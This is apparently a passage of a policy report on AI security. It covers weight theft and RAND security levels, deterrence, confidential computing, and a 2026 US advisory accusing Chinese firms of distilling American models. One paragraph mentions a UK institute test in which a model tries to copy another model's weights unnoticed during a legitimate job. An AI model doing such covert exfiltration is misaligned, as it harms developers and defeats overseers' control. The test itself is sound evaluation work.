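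The case for leaving out free speech is stronger. If a public body close to the prime minister graded chatbots' political opinions, developers might feel pressure to change lawful answers. The institute can still measure whether a chatbot changes voters' minds without judging which opinions are right. Testers can also check for bias in practical help without taking a political position. For example, they can detect whether a model writes weaker job applications for people with foreign names by changing only the name and comparing the results.

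### Stealing the model itself

A developer's safeguards, account bans and delayed releases all depend on keeping the model's weights (its trained parameters) secret. A thief who copies the weights in effect has an open-weight model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

Cybersecurity agencies know how intruders steal files, and the safety institutes know which models would be most dangerous if stolen. The UK institute has built a test in which a model tries to copy another model's weights unnoticed while doing a legitimate job. It also planned to simulate attacks on developers' networks with different levels of protection. These tests can show whether an AI could steal the weights, but they don't cover other methods, such as a foreign intelligence service bribing an employee.

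Gekker and colleagues published their agenda in July 2026. It brings together work by researchers from the American research organisation RAND, the security firm Irregular and others. Fourteen people from government, industry and civil society scored the priorities at a workshop. The top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The government would decide in advance how to respond, for instance with sanctions, and would publish enough of its plans to influence a would-be thief. The United States has such strategies for other fields, but "no office currently owns" the job of extending them to AI.

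Deterrence has its own difficulties. The government can often identify an attacker but may be unable to prove it publicly without revealing its sources. Spies could also use a public list of protected models to find targets.

Technical protection takes time. Gekker and colleagues use RAND's scale of security levels and estimate how long developers would need to reach the upper three:

- *Level 3*, against moderately sophisticated attackers: about one year.
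- *Level 4*, against highly sophisticated attackers: two to three years.
- *Level 5*, against states with billion-dollar budgets: at least five years, and only with government help, such as isolated sites and counterintelligence.

Five years is a very long time when the UK institute measures the growth of hacking ability in months.

Developers also have too little reason to pay for the highest level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better protection costs a developer $100 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the protection saves it an average of $50 million a year, half of what the protection costs. If a theft would also cost everyone else $3 billion, the total saving is $200 million a year, or twice the cost. The protection is then worth buying for society but not for the developer, which is a good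 reason for governments to subsidise or require it.

One proposed technical measure, confidential computing, shields a model's weights in a protected area of the processor while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects them only in storage and in transit. A more ambitious design, the secure weight module, would keep the weights inside tamper-resistant hardware that can only answer queries. It is probably several years from production.

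Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and would benefit if governments required more of them. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. This conflict of interest matters more for the recommendations on audits and testing than for the one on deterrence, which Irregular has no obvious way to sell. The rankings are still the opinions of a small group.

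There is little public evidence on how often states try to steal model weights. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who consistently reported that states were targeting American AI. In the best-documented case they cite, a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing trade secrets, including hardware designs, for China's benefit. Google reported in February 2026 that it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups, though some could have gone undetected.

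### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfectly secure storage would not stop others from copying a model through the answers it has to give customers. Developers legitimately train small models on the answers of their own larger ones, a practice called distillation, but a competitor can do the same with another company's model. BSI's catalogue describes a similar case, in which someone copies summaries. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses, and their proposed hardware would not solve it.

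In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models since at least late 2024. The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions.

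Figures from Anthropic help explain why such copying is hard to detect. Lawfare reported that the company counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer might also reach that number. The pattern becomes visible only when somebody connects the accounts, which is harder if the copyist spreads them across several providers.

The agencies' evidence has weaknesses. They say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had copied GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early that year and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. Later versions of V3 could explain part of the discrepancy. The agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present no direct evidence of state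 direction. China's embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copyists without telling them, for instance by showing less of a model's reasoning. According to SecureWorld, the agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This exception matters because an evaluator who sends thousands of questions on one subject can look very much like a copyist. A researcher without an agreement with the developer could unknowingly test a weakened model and underestimate what the unaltered one can do.

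Nobody is clearly responsible for organising the exchange of information. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who should convene it or how the law would protect companies that take part. Gekker and colleagues suggest a dedicated centre like those that banks and energy companies use to warn each other about attacks. CISA would be a natural partner because it already coordinates such exchanges.

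The three agencies present the harm mainly as a threat to American technological leadership. A safety institute would also ask which dangerous abilities the copy has acquired and whether it still refuses harmful requests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, raised the loss of guardrails in April, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he meant those intended to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Those guardrails have little to do with viruses or hacking.

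Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why both kinds of evidence are needed. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) notes that Kratsios had already made this accusation in July. Yet the British and American institutes found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking. The agencies list software engineering and mathematics among the skills Moonshot copied, but not hacking, so the company may not have tried to copy that skill. The amount of data taken is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and the institutes would have to test each suspected copy to find out what it can do.
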